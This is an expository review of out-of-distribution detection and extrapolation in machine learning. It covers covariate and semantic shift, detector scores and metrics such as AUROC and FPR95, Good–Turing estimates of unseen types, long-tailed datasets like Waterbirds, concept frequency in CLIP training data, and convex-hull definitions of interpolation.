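# Extrapolation, thin training data and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs

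## What it means for an input to fall outside the training distribution

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input unlike its training data. Such a model is a function that a computer has fitted to a finite set of examples. Most of the new inputs it receives in use resemble those examples, but some do not. Detecting the unfamiliar ones lets a system decline to answer or hand the case to a person. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the term to 2017. The underlying problem is older. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) trace formal definitions of "discordant observations" back to the nineteenth century.

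A classifier trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other, because those are its only possible outputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), who use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the classifier may do so with high confidence if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs, however little it resembles either animal.

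The arithmetic inside the network explains why. Successive layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, and the activations of the last hidden layer are the *features*. A final layer combines the features into one number per class, the *logits*. The *softmax* function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. With a logit of a for cat and b for dog,

p(cat) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

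Logits of 4 and 1 give a probability of 0.95 for cat, and so do logits of −6 and −9, because only the difference between them matters. The probabilities for cat and dog always sum to 1, which leaves none for "neither". The least certain output the network can give is an even split, which is also the right output for a blurred animal that could be either. Training strengthened only features that helped to tell cats from dogs, so nothing in training favored a feature for wings.

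### Sample, distribution, density and support

The photographs the classifier learned from are its training sample, or training set. Statistical theory treats them as independent draws from a *training distribution*, a probability distribution over every possible photograph together with its correct label. We never observe the distribution itself. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish the sample from the distribution by the error associated with each. Empirical risk is a model's average loss over the n examples in the sample, and true risk is its expected loss over the whole distribution. Empirical risk approaches true risk as n grows, but this is reassuring only for inputs from the same distribution. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives ordinary examples of inputs that break the same-distribution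 assumption, such as new road conditions for a self-driving car, or different patients and hospital protocols for a medical classifier.

A distribution's *density* at a point is the probability it places per unit of volume around that point, and its *support* is the region to which it gives any probability at all. For a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is about 0.40 at zero and about 0.004 at three. Roughly 95% of the probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96, but Ruff and colleagues note that the support is the entire number line, so no number falls outside it. For many distributions, then, requiring an unusual input to lie outside the support is too strict. Ruff and colleagues instead define the unusual region as the set of points whose density is at or below some small value.

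### Three reasons an input can be unfamiliar

An input can be unfamiliar because it is rare under the training distribution, because a finite sample happened to miss it, or because it came from another distribution. A model's output may look much the same in all three cases, but its designers should respond to each differently.

Ruff and colleagues give the LaPerm, an uncommon breed of cat, as an example of a rare input. The training set may hold two or three pictures of one, or none, but the correct label is still "cat". The remedy is to collect more pictures of rare breeds, or to give the few available ones more weight in training, and to keep classifying such inputs. A detector that rejects the LaPerm is wrong, and detectors do make this mistake. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) describes how, when a few classes have many examples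 and the others have few (a "long-tailed" dataset), detectors reject members of the rare classes and accept out-of-distribution inputs as members of the common ones. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report high false-positive rates and low accuracy on the rare classes in the same setting.

Training data can omit kinds of input by chance, and these omissions are easy to underestimate. Suppose that each of a hundred kinds of scene (a dog in snow, a cat from directly above) makes up one photograph in a thousand. A sample of 1,000 photographs misses any given kind with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. About 37 of the hundred kinds will therefore be absent from training, and together they will make up nearly 4% of future inputs. More data from the same source fixes this, since a sample of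 10,000 would miss almost none of them. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, warn against treating an absence of samples as proof of low density, because in many dimensions nearly all samples can fall in a region, the typical set, that excludes the point of highest density. A gap in the sample can also lie inside the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the training points, which is often used to separate interpolation from extrapolation.

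More training images of cats and dogs will not help a model handle an image of an aeroplane, which comes from a different distribution. An input from a different distribution is called *out-of-distribution* (OOD), and one from the training distribution is called *in-distribution* (ID). An OOD input need not look unusual. In an example from Zhang and Wischik, the training data follow the standard normal distribution, and a second source produces values from a much narrower normal distribution with the same mean. Nearly all the values from the second source fall in the middle of the training data, where the density is highest, so a test for low density would accept almost all of them. Nobody could say with any certainty which source a single value near zero came from.

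When the collection method excludes certain inputs, it is also easy to confuse inputs missing by chance with inputs from a different distribution. Tamang and colleagues describe someone who builds a handwriting dataset and throws out illegible characters. Even if the dataset is enormous, it comes from a distribution without messy writing, so collecting more data by the same rule will not fill the gap.

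Taken literally, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers any distribution that differs from the training distribution. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this definition as ambiguous because people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors, found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed a demanding one, which requires practically all of the new distribution to lie where the training distribution has no probability. Formally, for any fraction below one, some region must hold more than that fraction of the new distribution's probability and none of the training distribution's. A photograph of a car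 with the label "car" meets this condition for a dataset of labelled animals. A narrow bell curve does not meet it when the training distribution is a wide bell curve, since the wide one gives some probability to every interval. The formal definition therefore suits new classes but excludes many changes that a statistician would call a change of distribution.

The terms for individual inputs are no more settled. Li and colleagues reserve "anomaly" and "outlier" for inputs that differ markedly from other data but may still come from a low-density part of the training distribution. By that usage, the LaPerm is an anomaly and the aeroplane is an OOD input. Ruff and colleagues describe another convention, in which the LaPerm is an outlier and a dog among cats is an anomaly, but they drop the distinction because the methods for finding either are essentially the same. *Self-Supervised Anomaly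 Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some studies use all these terms interchangeably. But the shared methods are a reason to keep the terms distinct, because a method that looks only for low density cannot tell a rare cat from an aeroplane.

### Kinds of shift, and how far away they are

Whether a system should answer an OOD input depends on whether a correct answer exists among its possible outputs. Under *covariate shift*, one does. The distribution of inputs, P(X), has changed, but the distribution of labels given an input, P(Y|X), has not. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of dogs on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The best response is "dog", and flagging the picture is a fallback. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's own outputs are poorly suited to flagging such pictures, because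 designers build image networks to give the same output despite such changes.

*Semantic shift* occurs when an input's true class was not among the training classes, such as a fox or the aeroplane for the same classifier. Yang and colleagues describe it as a change in P(Y), the mix of labels. Tamang and colleagues describe it as a change in P(Y|X), which is broader and also covers cases where the correct label for the same input changes. When the class is new, every label the classifier can give is wrong, so the only good outcome is to reject the input.

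Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift belongs under OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because "dog" is still one of the classes. Yang and colleagues agree that most work concentrates on semantic shift, but they allow for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where operators may want the system to reject anything that departs from the training data. The dispute is more about purpose than mathematics, since a hospital can reasonably want a blurred image rejected while a photo-sorting app accepts it.

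*Near-OOD* inputs closely resemble the training data, while *far-OOD* inputs plainly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues take the near-OOD images from two other collections of everyday objects, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Their far-OOD images show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. They had to remove 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlapped with CIFAR, because a different dataset can still contain images like those in the training data.

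ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to judge how closely an outside dataset resembles them, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the outside datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows this practice. ImageNet's near-OOD group therefore contains the datasets that those detectors found hard, and a finding that detectors do worse on it partly reflects how the group was chosen. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proposes a category harder than either group, "adjacent" OOD, in which inputs overlap as much as possible with the training data, for instance the same face with an expression that was not among the training classes.

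### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector consists of a scoring function, which turns each input into a single number called the *OOD score*, and a threshold, which turns that number into a decision. The score might be the distance between an input's features and the training features, the largest softmax probability, or a density from a separate model. If the densities of both training and out-of-distribution inputs were known, the best score would be their ratio. Zhang and Wischik cite a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that this ratio gives the fewest errors of one kind for any fixed rate of the other. But nobody knows the density of all the out-of-distribution inputs that might appear, so each practical score is a substitute for that ratio.

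At any threshold, the detector can reject an ID input (a false alarm) or accept an OOD input (a miss). Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. In an invented example, the cat-and-dog classifier is given twenty photographs of animals and five of aeroplanes. The score is its largest softmax probability, and a high score means the input is treated as familiar. The animals score 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.54. The aeroplanes score as follows.

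| Aeroplane's score | Animals with a higher score, out of 20 | Accepted at a threshold of 0.62? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 16 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 18 | Yes |
| 0.58 | 19 | No |
| 0.52 | 20 | No |

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, so it requires no threshold. Of the 20 × 5 = 100 possible pairs of an animal and an aeroplane, the animal has the higher score in 10 + 16 + 18 + 19 + 20 = 83, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scoring would give 50% and perfect separation 100%.

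*FPR95* (the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, where lower is better) does use a threshold, set to accept 95% of the ID inputs. Here, accepting nineteen of the twenty animals means accepting every score of 0.62 or more. Three of the five aeroplanes also score that high, so the detector's FPR95 is 60%, even though its AUROC of 83% sounds respectable.

FPR95 also depends on the few lowest ID scores. If the animal at 0.62 had scored 0.76, the threshold would rise to 0.70 and only two aeroplanes would pass. FPR95 would drop from 60% to 40%, while AUROC would rise only from 83% to 85%. Papers also define FPR95 in opposite ways. Li and colleagues use the definition above, the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so they report the share of ID inputs that a detector rejects when it catches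 95% of OOD inputs. On the invented list, the detector has to catch all five aeroplanes to reach 95%, and it then rejects ten of the twenty animals, so its FPR95 is 50% by this definition. Neither version gives the number of false alarms in use, which also depends on how often aeroplanes appear.

Different kinds of evidence on how models and detectors handle unfamiliar inputs support different conclusions. Counts of training data can establish what a dataset contains and where it is thin, but not how a model will behave where the data are thin. A theorem holds wherever its assumptions hold, which leaves open whether real data satisfy them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, for instance, gives algorithms and sample sizes for settings in which detection is learnable. A controlled experiment varies one thing and holds the rest fixed, which can isolate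 a cause, but only in the setting the researchers built. Benchmark comparisons rank many methods on the same tests, but the ranking depends on which outside datasets the researchers chose. Observations of deployed systems cover the inputs that actually arrive and can establish that a failure happened. However, they seldom come with a full record of which inputs were unfamiliar, and without one it is hard to say how often a detector would have caught them.

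## Counts of what training data cover and where they are thin

Anyone with access to a training set can count what it contains, without training a model or choosing a test. The usual method is to sort the examples into types, such as cat breeds or pairings of an animal with a background, and count each type. Even a simple description of the inputs can define more types than the dataset has examples.

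### Combinations multiply faster than examples

Suppose that twenty yes-or-no attributes describe every photograph: indoors or not, at night or not, with a dog or without one, and so on. Each attribute doubles the number of possible combinations, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 of them. A set of 100,000 photographs can contain at most 100,000 different combinations, which leaves more than 90% without an example however carefully someone picks the photographs. With thirty attributes there are over a billion combinations, and even ten million photographs must miss 99% of them. (The number of examples needed for the convex hull to take in most new inputs also climbs steeply with the number of dimensions.)

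Random sampling falls short of these limits because some photographs repeat a combination. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), in its treatment of unseen species, gives the expected number of types without an example as K(1 − 1/K)^n for K equally likely types and n random draws. A million photographs would leave about 404,000 of the 1,048,576 combinations without an example, and ten million would leave about 76.

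But real attributes are seldom equally common, so the number of missing combinations is a poor measure of how often a system will encounter one. Suppose each of the twenty attributes is present in one photograph in ten, independently of the others. A typical photograph then has about two, and very few have eight or more. Ten million photographs would cover only about 78,000 combinations and miss the other 93%. Yet only about 0.3% of new photographs would show a missing combination, because nearly all the missing ones are very improbable.

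### The Good–Turing estimate

The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the probability that the next input will be of a type that the sample missed. It is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the sample size:

P(next input is of an unseen type) ≈ f₁ / n.

If 100,000 training examples include 3,000 types that occur exactly once, the estimate is 3,000 / 100,000, or 3%. If a system receives 10,000 inputs a day from the same source, about 300 of them would be of types absent from training. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for the method, but Good later forgot the details.

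To see why the estimate works, we can set aside one random example and treat the other 99,999 as the training set. That example is of a new type exactly when its type occurs once in the full sample, which is true of 3,000 of the 100,000 examples. If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected share of future inputs whose type is missing from n examples is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. The expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is almost the same when n is large. Computing the estimate doesn't require knowing the probabilities or the number of types. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) compared the estimate with the true value on two simulated distributions, one with equally likely types and one with steeply falling frequencies, and found it was close in both.

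The estimate covers only inputs from the training distribution, so a figure of 3% for photographs of cats and dogs does not predict how often someone will submit a photograph of an aeroplane.

The estimate also depends on how finely we divide the inputs. If two photographs count as the same type only when every pixel matches, almost every photograph is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. If the only types are "cat" and "dog", it is zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) counts units of text, and its clustering method left some paraphrases separate. This inflated the number of units seen once, so the paper reports its estimates as upper bounds on novelty. A useful division has to follow differences that matter to the task, and counting alone cannot identify them.

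### Long tails and slow filling

In the earlier example of a hundred equally common scenes, a tenfold larger sample missed almost none of them. Most real datasets need more examples to reach similar coverage because they are long-tailed, with a few common cases and many rare ones. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) reproduces counts from SUN, a collection of labelled scenes, that show this pattern across object classes. The pattern also appears within a class, in the combinations of visible parts of a bus or a person. A class with thousands of examples can therefore still have rare forms that the training set barely covers.

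A standard model of a long tail is the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With Feldman's choice of 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of new inputs from unseen types is therefore also about 17%. Doubling the sample to 100,000 lowers this estimate only to about 12%, because most of the added examples belong to types already in the sample.

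We can also use the sample to estimate how quickly more data would reduce the unseen share. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* estimates that, in a sample of n examples where f₂ types appear exactly twice, each further example reduces the unseen share by 2f₂/n². If 1,000 types appear twice in the sample of 100,000, the reduction is 0.0000002 per example, so 10,000 more examples would lower the unseen share from 3% to about 2.8%.

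Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, measured a similar effect in text. For pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words), they measured how often the next token in held-out text had never followed that pair in training. The share of such new continuations fell roughly as the pair's training count raised to the power −0.23, for pairs seen between one and a thousand times. At that rate, a pair must occur about twenty times as often for the share to halve. The share did not determine how well a model predicted the new continuations, however. With repeated training on the same text, one small language model became worse at predicting them, while another, without an added memory for short token sequences, improved.

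### Feldman's case for memorising rare examples

Feldman mainly asked what a learning algorithm should do with types it sees only once. He counts a label as memorised if the model gives it correctly after training on that example but would probably get it wrong if the example were left out. A type seen once in n examples might have a frequency of around 1/n, in which case more of its members are likely to turn up, or it might be so rare that it never recurs and memorising it would seem wasteful. One example is not enough to tell which, so an algorithm that doesn't memorise the types that never recur also fails to memorise the ones that do. In a long-tailed distribution, the types that recur add up to a substantial share of future inputs.

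In the Zipf example, each type seen once that an algorithm fails to fit raises its expected error by at least 0.47/n on average. An algorithm that fits none of these types has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible algorithm. With ten equally common classes, the best possible algorithm is wrong about 15% of the time. This agrees with the Good–Turing figure, since 17% of inputs are of unseen types and a random guess among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time.

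The argument holds only if a rare type's label is hard to infer from the other types. This is plausible for an animal that looks like a member of another class, but less so for the LaPerm, which a model might well label "cat" without having seen one. Feldman supports the argument with results from models trained with differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any single example can affect the result. On photographs of house numbers, these models reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same models trained without the guarantee. However, the guarantee limits the influence of common examples as well as rare ones, so the lost accuracy need not all come from rare types.

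The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear how far theoretical results of this kind extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

### Waterbirds: a thin combination of common attributes

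Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues designed the Waterbirds dataset to have a known gap (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of training images for each of the four combinations of bird and background, and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives their shares of the total.

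| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 (73.0%) | 184 (3.8%) |
| Waterbird | 56 (1.2%) | 1,057 (22.0%) |

The 4,795 training images include 1,113 waterbirds and 3,554 land backgrounds, but only 56 show a waterbird on land. Counting birds and backgrounds separately would not reveal this shortage.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so misclassifying every waterbird on land would lower it by only 1.2 points. A model that classifies birds partly by background still does well on the 95% of each kind shown against its usual background.

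The counts correctly showed where the model was weak, but how badly it did there depended largely on the training method. Sagawa and colleagues also used a method called group DRO, which trains the model to reduce its loss on whichever group has the highest loss. After a single pass through the data, accuracy on the worst group was 86.0% with group DRO and 6.7% with ordinary training.

No single number of examples is safe for every task. Sagawa and colleagues trained models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 images, about 25 times as many as the smallest group in Waterbirds, yet ordinary training reached only 41.1% on CelebA's worst group. Blond men made up 0.9% of the training set, close to the smallest group's 1.2% share in Waterbirds. The Waterbirds figures need some caution because some apparent mistakes on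 the original dataset may be labelling errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses a version with corrected labels.

### How often a concept occurs, and how well models handle it

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from standard tests appeared in five training sets collected from the web, the largest with 400 million captioned images. They counted an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with model accuracy. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the datasets.

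They then tested ten versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image and can classify the image by choosing the best-fitting caption. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency in the training data raised accuracy by roughly the same amount, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The trend persisted when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, so near-copies do not explain it.

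On a test of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Some of that gap may come from difficulty rather than rarity, since a wormsnake is easy to confuse with other snakes. The gap was smaller for more capable models.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found a similar pattern for facts. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The language model BLOOM-176B answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough. In a hand check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

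People who were given the background text did best on the questions with few relevant documents in the training data, which suggests that those questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every relevant document for a selection of questions, about 30% of the training text, and retrained a model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had had only a few, because the original model was already poor at them. This is much stronger evidence that the documents themselves produced the accuracy than a correlation would be.

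These models are all old now, and their scores are no guide to current systems, but the dataset counts go out of date more slowly. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept frequencies of four web datasets, despite large differences in size and filtering. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between text collections. Another web crawl therefore mostly adds more of what was already common, which helps explain why coverage of rare concepts improves slowly. Kandpal and colleagues expected little benefit from making a dataset five times larger. They had more success giving the model a relevant Wikipedia passage along with the question, which helped most on rare facts.

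In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the Good–Turing estimate to facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model (one trained only to imitate text) to state false birthdays at least 20% of the time. As in other uses of the estimate, facts seen exactly once stand in for those never seen, which the model can only guess. The result is a theorem rather than a measurement, and it assumes that the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated. It does not apply to a model that answers "I don't know".

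### Familiar concepts in new combinations

If models needed examples of every combination of the twenty attributes, collecting enough training data would be infeasible. Two studies from 2025 tested whether CLIP needs such examples, and their results at first seem to disagree.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected test photographs whose objects had each appeared in CLIP's training data, but never all together. These new combinations made up between 17% and 44% of the samples in the task of finding an image from its caption. CLIP did about as well on them as on combinations it had seen, and how often the individual objects appeared in training predicted its success.

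Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that a model's accuracy depends on how concepts are paired in its training data. They counted 21,718 distinct words in the captions of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. These words form about 236 million possible pairs, too many for any realistic dataset to cover well. To distinguish unusual pairings from unusual words, they compared how often each pair occurred with how often it would have occurred by chance. They then generated 200,000 images of paired concepts and tested whether CLIP could identify one of the two. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the least associated 5% of pairs than for the most associated 5%, and a much larger model reduced the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

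Differences between the tests explain at least some of the disagreement. Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs, so their new combinations were ones that people encounter, and they counted a scene of four objects as new even if every pair within it had appeared in training. Qu and Xie looked for the strangest pairs, and the program that drew their images may have drawn those pairs badly. But CLIP also lost up to 10 points when they pasted a small picture of an unrelated object into real photographs, so poor drawing of whole scenes probably isn't the full explanation. CLIP seems able to handle new combinations of familiar objects in ordinary scenes but to be less reliable when the pairing is odd.

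Qu and Xie also tried to fill the gap in the data by training CLIP further on photographs with pasted objects. This reduced the 10-point accuracy gap on new photographs of that kind to 1 point, but hardly changed the link between unusual pairings and lower accuracy on the generated images.

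## Theory: how to define extrapolation in high dimensions

Extrapolation is easy to define when each input is a single number. A model trained on people between 150 and 190 cm tall interpolates at 170 cm, inside the training range, and extrapolates at 210 cm, outside it. Images have thousands of dimensions, so the usual definition replaces the range with the convex hull of the training data.

A point lies in the convex hull of the training set if it is a weighted average of training points, with no negative weights and a total weight of one:

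x = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, where every αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + αₙ = 1.

The convex hull of three points in a plane is the triangle between them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a prediction as interpolation if the input falls inside the hull of the training points or on its boundary, and as extrapolation otherwise. Computing the whole hull is impractical in many dimensions, but it is practical to test whether a single point lies in it. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, do this with linear programming, which either finds weights that make the point a weighted average of the training points or establishes that none exist. A point is outside the hull exactly when some flat surface separates it from every training point.

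Machine-learning researchers also use "interpolation" to mean fitting the training data with zero error. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing this with the geometric sense. A network that fits all its training photographs perfectly interpolates in the zero-error sense, even if every new photograph lies outside the hull. A straight line drawn through scattered points may touch none of them, but its predictions within their range are still interpolation in the geometric sense.

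### Why new points fall outside the hull

Suppose that each input has 100 coordinates, each drawn independently from the standard bell curve. A new point will lie about 10 units from the centre, because its squared distance is a sum of 100 squares that average 1. If we project the training points onto the line from the centre through the new point, their positions also follow the standard bell curve, and the largest of a million is usually about 5. A flat surface perpendicular to the line, 7 units from the centre towards the new point, therefore separates the new point from the whole training set. The new point is outside the hull, although none of its coordinates need be unusual.

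Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi published in 1988, about points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. They take it to mean that a new point falls inside the convex hull of a sample only if the sample has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. For d = 100 that is about 1.1 × 10^13, roughly ten million times the number of training images in ImageNet. The theorem describes the limit as d grows, so the figure for 100 dimensions is only a guide.

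The threshold is also too low for a typical new point to fall inside the hull, although Balestriero and colleagues present it as sufficient. Half the volume of a 100-dimensional ball lies in the outermost 0.7% of its radius. A flat surface through a point there, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts off less than 10^-93 of the ball's volume. A sample of 10^13 points would almost certainly have none in that region, which would leave the new point outside the hull. Bárány and Füredi originally asked whether any sampled point would lie in the hull of the others, which takes far fewer points. Correcting the threshold strengthens the case that new points fall outside the hull.

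Most arrangements of pixels look like noise, so real images are not spread evenly through a ball. Researchers often suppose that they lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension, called a manifold. New points on a manifold can still fall outside the hull of the training data. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, but the hull of a finite sample of its points is a polygon, and any new point on the circle falls outside that polygon.

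Balestriero and colleagues simulated data on a one-dimensional path that bends through several dimensions. The sample needed for a given chance of interpolation still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the path bent through. When they confined the data to a flat four-dimensional space, adding dimensions around it did not change the sample needed. The sample size therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

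They then tested images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet. They found that the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they included more pixels, whether they used small central patches or shrunken versions of the images. They also tried 512-dimensional descriptions of each image, produced by a random linear projection, an untrained ResNet-18 and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They selected 10, 20 or 30 of these dimensions at random and computed the share of test images inside the hull.

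| Images | Source of the dimensions | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST | Untrained network | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| MNIST | Trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | Random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR | Untrained network | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| CIFAR | Trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
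| ImageNet | Untrained network | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ImageNet | Trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |

For ImageNet with the trained network, the share drops from 90% to 1%. Three of the nine figures at 30 dimensions are well above zero, at 14%, 15% and 22%, though the 14% is uncertain by about 12 points either way. So interpolation is not always negligible at 30 dimensions, but these figures are upper limits for the full 512. If a test point is a weighted average of training points in all 512 dimensions, the same weights work for any 30 of them, so adding dimensions can move points out of the hull but not into it.

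Two-dimensional pictures of a dataset can make interpolation look much more common than it is. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the convex hull of the others, and plotted them using eight popular methods for reducing data to two dimensions. All eight methods lost this property.

### Accuracy and distance from the hull

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model will do on new inputs. If nearly every test image is outside the hull and good classifiers still label most of them correctly, then being outside is weak evidence that a classifier will mislabel an image.

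Membership can be more informative when there are fewer dimensions. Barbiero and colleagues compared three standard classifiers on 109 datasets with 2 to 3,758 features. They used the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, missing a class and assigning it wrongly, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Classifier | Average F1 inside the hull | Average F1 outside |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
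| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All three did somewhat worse outside the hull. Points outside it also tend to be farther from the training data, and that distance, rather than the hull itself, may explain the gap. Differences between datasets may also matter, because a dataset whose test points all fall outside the hull counts only toward the outside average. Barbiero and colleagues also point out that the hull test becomes useless when there are more features than examples. The hull is then flat within the larger space, like a sheet of paper in a room, and a new point will almost never fall exactly on it.

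Distance from the hull can be informative even when membership is not. Earlier the same year, Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had found that all the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 were outside the hull. For CIFAR-10, their distances from it ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter, with an average of 10%. Randomly shuffling the pixel values in every image left the test images outside the hull, but orders of magnitude farther away. "Outside the hull" thus covers both ordinary new photographs and images close to noise. Yousefzadeh therefore describes image classification as moderate extrapolation, and distinguishes it from asking an object classifier to find tumours in liver scans.

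The smallest change that would move a test image to the hull also tended to alter the object in the picture, so the direction to the hull is informative too. Yousefzadeh cites related work with Furong Huang that reduced each MNIST image to 100 numbers. The distances from a test image to the separate hulls of the ten digits predicted its label more than 98.5% of the time.

Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, responded more directly to Balestriero and colleagues by examining the 64 features of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Every test image was still outside the hull, but 78.3% were closer to the hull than to the nearest decision boundary, where the network's answer would change. Moving each test image to the nearest point of the hull in feature space did not change accuracy, but doing the same with raw pixels cut accuracy from above 90% to 33%.

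Some of the remaining images were ambiguous to the network. One showed a bird between parallel wires, a pattern unlike anything in the training set. Its features were 2.14 units from the hull and 0.37 from a decision boundary. When Yousefzadeh edited out the wires, the distance to the hull fell to 0.61 and the distance to the boundary rose to 1.23. This is good evidence that distance in feature space reflects something relevant to classification, although the evidence comes from one network and from images of the classes that network was trained on. Yousefzadeh suggests using the same geometry to detect OOD inputs but does not measure how well that would work.

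### Definitions that disagree

Several other definitions of extrapolation do not use the convex hull. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) contrasts two of them. Under the first, an input requires extrapolation if it lies outside the support of the training distribution. The second also includes inputs inside the support that lie beyond the available data. Engelke and colleagues consider the first too restrictive for many practical problems, because sparse data can make prediction difficult inside the support too.

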